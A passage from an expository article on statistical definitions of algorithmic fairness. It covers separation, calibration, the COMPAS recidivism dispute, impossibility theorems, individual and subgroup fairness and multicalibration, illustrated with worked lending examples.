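Separation allows group membership to affect decisions only through the true outcome. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as the viewpoint of the people judged, since a defendant who would not reoffend wants the same chance of release as any other such defendant. Hardt and colleagues named this criterion equalised odds, and used equal opportunity for a weaker version that applies only to people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. A still looser version for scores, called balance for the positive or negative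 class, requires only that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group.

Which type of error harms the person being judged depends on which outcome is called "positive". If the positive outcome is repayment, the harmful error is a false negative, where a lender refuses someone who would have repaid. Court risk tools usually treat rearrest as the positive outcome, so the harmful error is a false positive, where someone is rated high risk but would not have been rearrested.

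Hardt and colleagues preferred separation partly because of the incentives it creates. A perfect model always satisfies it, and a more accurate one satisfies it more easily. If a lender predicts badly for one group, it can't reject a larger share of that group's good borrowers as a result. It has to accept worse decisions for other groups or collect better data.

However, better data will not always help. *Classification* notes that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalising them makes predictions worse for somebody. In the example, if a repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default costs it three, the lender gains 400 − 300 = 100 units on group A and loses 480 − 160 = 320 on group B. Defenders answer that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by mistakes. If nothing can narrow a large gap, they would ask whether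 the lender should use predictions at all.

A more basic objection is that separation and sufficiency are both measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. A model that copied the prejudiced managers' reviews from the previous section would satisfy both criteria perfectly when measured against those reviews, and still pass over fifteen good workers in one group.

Scholars disagree about what unequal errors show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence that the decision maker doesn't care about the groups equally. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, considers such a difference only suggestive, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The lending example supports her view. The model treats repayers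 the same in both groups, and does the same for defaulters, but it makes 100 errors of each kind in group A and 160 false positives and 40 false negatives in group B.

### Sufficiency and calibration

A lender doesn't know who will repay, only what score each applicant has. Sufficiency takes this viewpoint: among people with the same score, the same share should repay in every group, so that the lender learns nothing more from knowing the group. Calibration adds that the score must be the right number. A score is calibrated within groups if, for every score *r* and group *a*,

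P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = *r*.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, but a sufficient score need not be calibrated. For example, 80% of the people who score 0.7 might repay in both groups. The lender can calibrate such a score by replacing each value with the repayment rate of the people who received it, so that 0.7 becomes 0.8. For most purposes, the two properties are therefore equivalent.

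The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. Without it, he says, the same score would be different evidence for different groups, which amounts to treating people differently because of their group. Hu replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an imperfect score can't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. It may mean the same thing for men and women, or for black and white applicants, but something different for other groups they belong to.

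Calibration can expose one simple kind of prejudice. If a loan officer took 0.1 off the score of everyone in group B, people in that group with a score of 0.7 would repay 80% of the time, and the gap would show up in the records. But ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores even when calibration isn't required. In *Classification*, a standard model trained without that requirement to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This generally requires that the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies. When it can, requiring sufficiency changes little about what companies already do.

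Sufficiency also allows very large gaps between groups. Suppose the lender has good information on group A and gives half of its members a score of 0.8 and half a score of 0.2. It knows nothing about individuals in group B, so it gives all of them the group's base rate, 0.2. Sufficiency holds because, in both groups, each score matches the share of people with that score who repay. With a threshold of 0.75, the lender approves 500 people from group A and rejects everyone in group B, including the 200 who would have repaid.

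Real credit scores show a milder form of this. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve figures from 2003 covering 174,047 people, and assumes that a default costs six times what a good loan earns. At each score, repayment rates were fairly similar across racial groups, but at the most profitable thresholds, the true positive rate was twice as high for Asian as for black borrowers. Under independence, which requires equal approval rates, the false positive rate for black borrowers was more than three times that for Asian borrowers.

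A lender's decisions can also violate sufficiency even when they are based on a calibrated score. If a perfectly calibrated score gives every approved applicant in one group 0.95 and every approved applicant in the other 0.80, the positive predictive values are 95% and 80%.

### The choices behind any definition

All of these calculations start with a table of people, decisions and outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues list the choices people make before creating that table, and a group criterion cannot be used to check any of them.

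A lender's overall goal may be profit, and equal error rates won't satisfy someone who objects to that goal. The population is also a choice. If the lender in the example discouraged half of group B from applying, and those people were typical of the group, every rate in the table would stay the same. The available decisions matter too, because an equal distribution of two bad options would pass any of the tests. Studies of bail usually consider only release or detention, but a court could also send text reminders of hearings, or pay for transport and childcare. A lender could offer a longer loan at lower interest.

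A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. It can calculate selection rates from its decisions alone, and positive predictive values from the loans it made. True and false positive rates also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender has to estimate those rates with a model or by assumption.

Mitchell and colleagues identify three further assumptions in the usual way of adding up errors. It treats decisions as separate, although refusing one member of a family may affect whether another can repay. It also treats them as symmetric, so that refusing a loan for education counts the same as refusing one for a holiday home, and as simultaneous, which ignores how people may change their behaviour in response.

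Finally, someone has to define the groups and the possible outcomes. Most definitions started with two groups and a yes/no decision, but hospitals sort patients into several levels of urgency and lenders offer several tiers of credit. Analysts often simplify by comparing one category with all the rest. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that this can hide disparities among the merged categories. For example, an urgent patient placed in a slower queue and one sent home would both count as "not urgent", even if the patients wrongly sent home came mostly from one group. They propose measures that keep the categories apart. They also observe that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it, so developers have to make many of these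 choices themselves.

### Three views of equal opportunity

People who prefer different criteria often disagree about what equal opportunity means. The textbook's chapter *Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes three views of equal opportunity, all broader than the criterion of the same name, which only compares true positive rates.

| View | What it asks for | Who bears the cost | Nearest group criterion |
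|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similar treatment for people who are similarly qualified now | Nobody, since better decisions also serve the decision maker | Calibration within groups |
| Middle | Decisions that discount differences caused by past injustice | The decision maker, who may pass it on | Separation |
| Broad | A society in which people of equal ability and ambition can do equally well | Taxpayers | Independence |

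The narrow view is close to what people usually mean by meritocracy. Calibration fits this view because a lender may consider whatever is relevant to repayment, and group membership should add nothing to the prediction. But the view leaves open what counts as relevant. An employer who looked for workers willing to accept low pay, and treated all such workers alike, would satisfy the narrow view.

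On the middle view, a decision maker must also consider why people differ. Texas, for example, guarantees places at its state universities to students in the top 10% of their high-school class, which helps able students from poorly funded schools. Taken to its limit, the view would require a bank to make a large loan to somebody who can't repay it, because he could have repaid it in a more just world. The view is loosely linked to separation, since a high rate of wrongful refusals or detentions burdens a group's members and their families in ways that may prolong an existing disadvantage.

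The broad view, which the philosopher John Rawls developed most fully, concerns institutions such as schools more than any single decision. Independence resembles it in aiming for equal results. Supporters of independence can accept that individuals differ in ability and ambition, and argue that these differences cancel out across large groups. But equal shares of loans or jobs today would not by themselves give people equal prospects in life. The chapter concludes that none of the statistical criteria has a strong moral foundation, although each captures part of what people mean by fairness.

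The economist John Roemer says the disagreement is about "when the competition starts". Suppose group B repays loans less often because its members have less secure jobs. Someone who thinks the competition had already started when group B's members took those jobs will accept a single threshold for everyone. Someone who thinks it had not fairly started may want the lender to use a lower threshold for group B and absorb some of the losses, or the government to deal with the insecure jobs.

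## Can the group definitions all hold at once?

When base rates differ between groups, no model can satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency together, except in degenerate cases, so a lender usually has to choose between these views. Darlington showed much the same for admission tests in 1971, and machine-learning researchers rediscovered it after a 2016 dispute over an American court tool.

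### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, now Equivant, sells a risk tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Defendants answer a questionnaire that covers past arrests, work, housing, drug use and crime among their friends, among other topics, but leaves out race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

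ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the tool. They obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and matched pretrial defendants' scores with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive is a defendant who scored above "low" but had no new arrest within two years.

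| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
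| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, the tool had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, the ratio was three to one.

Northpointe replied that the positive predictive values were about equal, so a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Other critics pointed out that the scores were calibrated. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked both claims on the same data and found them approximately true. She also found that the error rates differed between the groups wherever she put the cut-off.

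Both sides had calculated correctly. The 805 black defendants in the second row are 45% of the black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of the black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk. The first figure is the error rate from the defendants' viewpoint, and the second is the error rate from the judge's. ProPublica made this point in its answer to Northpointe, saying that the tool might serve judges well but looked very different to the people it had wrongly classified.

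The data have since turned out to be flawed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the reporters had kept people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had a new arrest. This put 998 too many reoffenders into the dataset. Without them, the base rate falls from 51% to 43% for black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates stay the same, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, while the predictive values that Northpointe relied on become slightly less equal. Northpointe had used the same files and had not noticed the mistake.

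Other problems are harder to correct. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises objections by Bao and colleagues, who consider arrests a poor measure of offending and point out that there is no reliable record to check them against. If the police are more likely to catch a black reoffender than a white one, the table understates white reoffending, and the figures on both sides are wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the files don't clearly show whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial. It also relays advice against demonstrating new methods on the COMPAS data, since results without context could mislead people debating criminal justice.

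### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that some gap in COMPAS's error rates was unavoidable once the predictive values were equal and the base rates were not. Her argument needs only the confusion table. In a group with base rate *p*, true positives make up TPR × *p* of all members, and false positives make up FPR × (1 − *p*). Among the people marked positive, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. This gives

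FPR × (1 − *p*) = TPR × *p* × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The first factor is the odds of a positive outcome in the group. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must be proportional to these odds.

The lender of the previous section had base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Its model had equal error rates but positive predictive values of 80% and 50%. Suppose the lender now wants both the positive predictive value and the true positive rate to be 80% in each group:

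- Group A: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%

To achieve this, the lender must approve 160 of the 200 repayers in group B and only 40 of the 800 defaulters. A defaulter in group A is then four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group B. The lender could instead hold the false positive rate at 5% and the positive predictive value at 80% in both groups, but then it could approve only 20% of the repayers in group A, compared with 80% in group B.

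The identity explains only part of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. Across all defendants, its true positive rate was 63% and its positive predictive value was 61%. If both groups had those values, the base rates in ProPublica's table would imply false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap would be 16 percentage points, compared with the actual 21.

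The effect of such a gap depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were two years longer than the minimum, a 21-point gap would mean about five extra months for the average black defendant who would not have reoffended. If a high score brought help instead of punishment, as with some tools that probation officers use, the same gap would have the opposite effect.

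### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes/no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their conditions are calibration within groups and balance for both classes, here repayers and defaulters. Balance is a weaker condition than separation, so where calibration and balance can't both hold, calibration and separation can't either.

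The proof goes as follows.

1. Calibration fixes each group's total score. If 100 people score 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and 70 of them repay. Adding up over every score, the group's total equals its number of repayers, which is 500 in group A and 200 in group B.
2. Call the average score of defaulters *x* and the average score of repayers *y*. By the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups.
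3. In a group with base rate *p*, the average score over all members is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. By step 1 it is also *p*. Setting the two equal and solving for *y* gives *y* = 1 − *x*(1 − *p*)/*p*.
4. On a graph of *x* against *y*, this is a straight line for each group. Group A's line is *y* = 1 − *x* and group B's is *y* = 1 − 4*x*. Both pass through the point *x* = 0, *y* = 1. Their slopes differ, so they meet nowhere else.
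5. At that point every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict disappears.

For a lender with imperfect information, the lines show how large the unfairness has to be. If defaulters have an average score of 0.1 in both groups, calibration requires repayers to have an average score of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

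When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions at once, but it may not be useful. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets all three, but it doesn't help the lender distinguish between applicants. Whether a more informative score can also meet them depends on the data.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to loan officers and judges who estimate risks in their heads. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of who carries it must either be skewed for one sex or give one sex a higher average risk than the other, among healthy people or among carriers.

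*Classification* points out that the conflict arises when separation and sufficiency apply to the same thing, either the score or the decision. A lender can therefore avoid it by keeping a calibrated score and making decisions with equal error rates, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. The lender may then refuse an applicant in one group whose score would have qualified for a loan in the other.

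### The other two pairs

Independence also conflicts with each of the other criteria. A group's selection rate is TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*). If separation holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so the selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. For the lender's original model, this is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the 18-point gap that made it fail independence. The gap closes only if TPR equals FPR, which would mean repayers have no better chance of a loan than defaulters.

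Independence and sufficiency conflict when groups have different base rates. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate, so the groups' average scores also differ, which independence forbids. This conflict is the most absolute of the three because even a perfect score cannot satisfy both criteria.

Some of these results depend on there being only two outcomes. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett construct a case with eight outcomes in which separation and sufficiency both hold. Members of one group toss three fair coins, and members of the other toss three coins that each land heads a quarter of the time. The outcome to predict is the exact sequence, such as heads, tails, heads, and the score is the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the score, whichever group a person belongs to. Sufficiency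 holds because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely within each group. Both conditions hold even though the score does not always reveal the sequence. The example is artificial, but it shows that the theorems should not be applied unchanged to decisions with many possible outcomes.

### How much conflict remains if near-equality is enough?

Since auditors allow some tolerance, the practical value of the theorems depends on how they behave under one. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the two base rates are within *f*(ε) of each other, or the average score of actual positives is at least 1 − *f*(ε) in both groups, where

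*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε shrinks towards zero, *f*(ε) does too, but slowly. It is about 0.32 at a tolerance of 5% and about 0.11 at 1%. The lender's base rates are only 0.30 apart, so with a 5% tolerance the theorem alone does not rule out a fair score. The lines in the proof give a much tighter limit for this case. If calibration is exact and defaulters average *x* in both groups, the repayers' averages differ by (1 − *x*) − (1 − 4*x*) = 3*x*. Keeping that difference below 0.05 requires *x* below about 0.017, which is close to perfect prediction.

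In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell and Bynum (2023) argue that the impossibility matters less in practice than in theory. They show that if an auditor allows a small margin, many models have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. They also found such models in experiments on five real datasets.

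We can calculate when this works, starting with the lender's model in group A and allowing a margin of five percentage points on each rate.

| | Group A | Group with base rate 40% | Group with base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 78% | 59% |

With base rates of 50% and 40%, every rate is within the margin. With 50% and 20%, the positive predictive value is 21 points too low even in the best case the margin allows, shown in the last column. A tolerance can remove the conflict when base rates are fairly close, but it does little to reduce it when the gap is as large as the lender's.

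Someone also has to decide whether a margin of five percentage points is small enough to accept. Among the 1,795 black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest, five points is about 90 people with a wrong rating. That margin may be acceptable when choosing who sees an advertisement but not when deciding who goes to jail.

Benger and Ligett take a different approach and map every combination of violations that a model could have. They measure each violation as mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. The separation gap is what the group reveals about the score among people with the same outcome. The sufficiency gap is what the group reveals about the outcome among people with the same score. The two are linked by an exact equation:

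sufficiency gap = separation gap + *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*A*; *R*).

*I*(*A*; *Y*) depends only on the population and is above zero whenever base rates differ. The last term, *I*(*A*; *R*), measures how much the score reveals about the group, and so how far it violates independence. If a lender removes all trace of the group from its scores, this term is zero and the sufficiency gap is at least *I*(*A*; *Y*). To satisfy sufficiency, the score has to reveal at least as much about the group as the outcome does.

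If each possible model is a point on a graph of the two gaps, the points form a convex region, because a lender can use one model for a random share of applicants and another for the rest. The lower edge of the region shows the smallest sufficiency gap possible for each separation gap. When the inputs contain all the information that group membership gives about the outcome, this edge never rises as the separation gap grows, and it eventually reaches zero. Because the edge is convex, a lender that starts from perfect sufficiency may be able to reduce the separation gap by a relatively large amount while adding only a small sufficiency gap, so it doesn't have to choose one criterion and abandon the other.

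But if the inputs carry less information about the group than the outcome does, no model can satisfy sufficiency. A lender that deletes race and its closest proxies may put itself in this position, which is another argument against fairness through unawareness. Because the measure averages over everyone, a serious disparity in a small group barely affects it. Benger and Ligett also leave open how to compute the best models efficiently.

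### Which of the criteria does fairness require?

A compromise between criteria makes sense only if fairness requires more than one of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) lists eleven proposed criteria and uses an example about people who carry weighted coins to argue that only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

In a simplified version, two rooms each hold 200 people, and each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, half the coins are marked 0.9 and half 0.1. In the second, half are marked 0.6 and half 0.4. An algorithm uses the mark as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. About 100 coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%. The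 algorithm treats everyone alike, and no better prediction is possible. The rates differ only because coins in the second room are harder to predict. Hedden shows that a clearly fair algorithm of this kind can violate all ten of the other criteria at once.

If he is right, the impossibility theorems pose no moral dilemma, because a calibrated score can be fair even if it fails the other tests. He allows that a failed test may be evidence of unfairness. Hellman takes a similar view of the balance between the two types of error. In ProPublica's table, the false positive rate for black defendants is 1.6 times their false negative rate, while for white defendants it is about half. A single cut-off usually produces such a pattern when one group has higher scores, so the pattern doesn't prove unequal concern for the two groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also casts doubt on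 comparing error rates. It grants that people understandably read a gap as a sign of a badly designed algorithm or bad data, but argues that definitions based on error rates have deep statistical limitations.

*People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system. But it denies that his argument applies to most systems in use today, and holds that some criteria may still be necessary for some of the most common ones. Unlike the mark on a coin, which is a fact about that coin, a defendant's score depends on which questions Northpointe chose to ask and on how other people with similar answers behaved. If the questions are more informative about one group, the company has partly caused the resulting errors. The lender in the previous section, which had good data on group A and none on group B,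 had a calibrated score but refused everybody in group B.

Hedden can answer this because he separates predictions from the decisions people base on them. The score could be fair even if the lender is unfair for relying on it or for not collecting better data. This answer protects his argument but limits it to predictions. A defendant in jail is complaining about a decision, and calibration does not show whether that decision was fair.

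Others doubt that even calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias. If algorithms are no different, a court could adjust scores after the fact to narrow a gap in false positive rates. But Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if the same score means a different risk in each group, whoever uses it has a clear incentive to treat the groups differently. A judge who learned of the adjustment could mentally undo it by taking race into account.

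## What do individual, subgroup and causal definitions add?

Independence, separation and sufficiency compare rates across a few large groups. Those rates can match even when a lender treats two nearly identical applicants differently, or favours black men and white women over everyone else. The rates also don't show what caused a gap between groups. Researchers have therefore proposed definitions that compare individuals, cover many overlapping groups, or model the causes of a decision.

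### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that equal selection rates are not enough for fairness. An advertiser could show an offer at the same rate to a minority and a majority, but choose minority members who are likely to want it and majority members who almost certainly don't. Nearly everyone who clicks on it would then belong to the minority. In another of their examples, the most talented students in one culture study engineering and the most talented in another study finance. A firm that ignores applicants' culture and recruits only from finance will pick the wrong people from the first culture, even if it hires equal shares of both.

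Their alternative, individual fairness, starts from a measure *d*(*x*, *y*) of how different two people are for the task at hand. The "awareness" in the title refers to this measure. A decision rule *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes/no decision, *D* can simply be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on the measure, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

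Giving everyone the same chance of approval always meets this condition, so the lender still has to choose among the rules that meet it, and it picks the one with the smallest expected loss. Finding that rule is a linear programme, which means minimising a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software can solve it efficiently. The unknowns here are the applicants' chances of approval. Each pair of applicants adds a constraint, and a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs.

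Suppose P, Q and R apply for loans from the lender that earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses three on a default. P and Q are 0.2 apart, Q and R are 0.3 apart, and P and R are 0.5 apart.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Expected profit | Approval chance, profit only | Approval chance, individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | +0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| Q | 70% | −0.2 | 0% | 30% |
| R | 50% | −1.0 | 0% | 0% |

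Once P's chance passes 20%, the lender has to raise Q's chance along with it, which is still profitable because P earns more than Q costs. Past 50%, it would have to raise R's chance too, and R costs more than P earns. So the lender stops at 50%, and its expected profit falls from 0.4 to 0.14. The resulting rule is a lottery, and P, the best applicant, bears much of the burden of fairness to Q. A single cut-off usually violates the condition because two people on either side of it can be almost identical.

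Individual fairness does not guarantee equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that, for yes/no decisions, the largest gap it allows between two groups equals the "earthmover distance" between them. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to make it match the other. If the groups differ greatly on the similarity measure, the gap can be large. For institutions that want equal rates anyway, Dwork and colleagues offer a version that keeps the condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. They argue that the measure may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

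### Who decides who is similar?

One objection is that nobody has such a measure. Dwork and colleagues called finding one among the most challenging parts of their framework, but replied that institutions already use measures of this kind, such as credit scores, and should make them public. A regulator could impose a measure, or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and everyone could then debate and improve it.

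Later researchers have tried to get the measure from human judgement. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs. No sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, so this method offers a weaker guarantee, between individual and group fairness.

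People may find it hard to put a number on how different two applicants are, but easier to say which of two people a third resembles more. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed how to learn a measure of similarity from such comparisons. Their algorithm looks for the weights on inputs, and on combinations of inputs, that best explain the answers. It allows for inconsistent answers by assuming that the judge is more likely to be right when the difference is large. They proved that the algorithm converges quickly to the true measure, and found in experiments that decisions that were fair by the learned measure were about as fair by the true one.

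The proof assumes that the answers reflect a true measure of this form. It therefore solves the problem of collecting the information but doesn't resolve the disagreement about what should count. If the judges share the prejudices of the managers whose reviews trained a hiring model, the learned measure will contain those prejudices too.

### Groups within groups

Checking more groups requires fewer assumptions. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of race and sex, and approves the following numbers.

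| | Women | Men | Approved by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| White | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| Approved by sex | 100 of 200 = 50% | 100 of 200 = 50% | 200 of 400 = 50% |

An auditor who compares women with men, and black applicants with white ones, can find no difference even though black women have a quarter of the chance that black men have. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave a more extreme version of this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Legal scholars already called the way race and sex combine "intersectionality", a term Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989. The problem also occurs without intent. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, several common methods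 for making models fairer often equalise rates for each attribute but leave large gaps between the combinations.

An auditor can't demand equal rates for every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, and nobody could have named that set in advance. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the demand to groups that a simple rule on protected attributes can describe, such as "black and female and over sixty". They also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and cap the product. This keeps chance differences in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it protects small groups less. A 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a one-point gap for half of them.

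The number of such groups doubles with each yes/no attribute, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as the well-known learning problem of finding a simple rule that predicts somewhat better than chance. The two problems are linked because membership of a group with an unusual approval rate helps to predict approval. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method exists for the worst case, but ordinary regression often works well enough in practice. The researchers used it to train models on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large class of groups.

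*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that there is no principled point at which to stop dividing people into smaller subgroups. Six options for religion, seven for race, twenty for country of origin and three for sexual orientation give 2,520 combinations. In a dataset of 100,000 people, the average combination would have about 40 people, and an approval rate estimated from 40 people can easily be off by eight percentage points by chance. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) raises the same objection to measures that compare the best-treated group with the worst-treated one.

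### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) similarly extended calibration to many groups. A score is multicalibrated, to within a tolerance α, if for every group *S* in a large collection and every score *v*, the people in *S* who score *v* have an average true probability within α of *v*. The definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group. The groups can overlap and need not involve any protected attribute.

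The definition addresses the case of the lender that gave all 1,000 members of group B a calibrated score of 0.2 and so refused them all. Suppose the lender's data show who has a secure job, but the model did not use this information for group B. Of the 200 people with secure jobs, 160 would repay, and of the other 800, only 40 would. Once the collection includes "group B with a secure job", the definition no longer allows a score of 0.2 for those 200 people.

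The algorithm finds such errors and corrects them one at a time.

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from an existing model.
2. For each group in the collection, sort the members into narrow bands by their current score.
3. In each band that is large enough, compare the average score with the observed rate of the outcome.
4. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift the score of everyone in that band by the difference.
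5. Repeat until no band needs correcting.

In the example, the algorithm raises the scores of the 200 people with secure jobs from 0.2 to 0.8. Only 5% of the remaining 800 members of group B would repay, so it lowers their scores from 0.2 to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.75, the lender now approves 200 people in group B, 160 of whom repay.

A correction for one group can spoil the scores of an overlapping group, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks the total squared distance between the scores *x* and the true probabilities *p*. If a band holds *m* people and its average is off by δ, then shifting everyone in it by δ reduces the total by

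Σ(*p* − *x*)² − Σ(*p* − *x* − δ)² = 2δ × *m*δ − *m*δ² = *m*δ².

So every correction brings the scores closer to the truth overall, even if it disturbs another group's scores. In the example, the two corrections remove 0.6² × 200 = 72 and 0.15² × 800 = 18 from the total. If *N* people all start with a score of 0.5, the total is at most *N*/4. If the algorithm corrects only bands that hold at least a share β of the population and are off by more than α, each step removes more than α²β*N*, so there are at most 1/(4α²β) steps. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, that is 10,000. With a limited sample, the observed rates are only estimates, so the bound in the paper is somewhat looser. The algorithm could also overfit the sample, since each correction determines which bands it checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle this by adding noise to the results of the checks, a technique from privacy research.

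The same calculation shows why enforcing multicalibration hardly reduces a model's accuracy. If enforcing it changes the model's scores a lot, the new scores are more accurate. Enforcing equal error rates does not guarantee this.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of examples multicalibration needs grows with about 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε². Halving the error takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for ordinary calibration. By the same measure, the amount of data that the original algorithm's guarantee required grew with 1/ε⁷, so halving the error took 128 times as much. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) adds that measuring how far a given model is from multicalibration can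 take more computation than training a multicalibrated one. This makes work harder for outside auditors, who test models that other people built.

*MCGrad* (2025) describes a version of multicalibration that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. The developer only has to list the protected inputs, and the algorithm finds the groups itself. In live tests on 27 models, it beat Platt scaling, a standard method that recalibrates scores with a single curve, on 24. This is good evidence that multicalibration works at scale and helps the company's predictions, but it doesn't show whether the people affected were treated more fairly.

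### The same numbers, two explanations

Multicalibration can make a score match the data as closely as the data allow, but it can't show that the data reflect an injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede this, accepting a criticism by Kilbertus and colleagues that applies to every criterion based only on observed scores, outcomes and characteristics.

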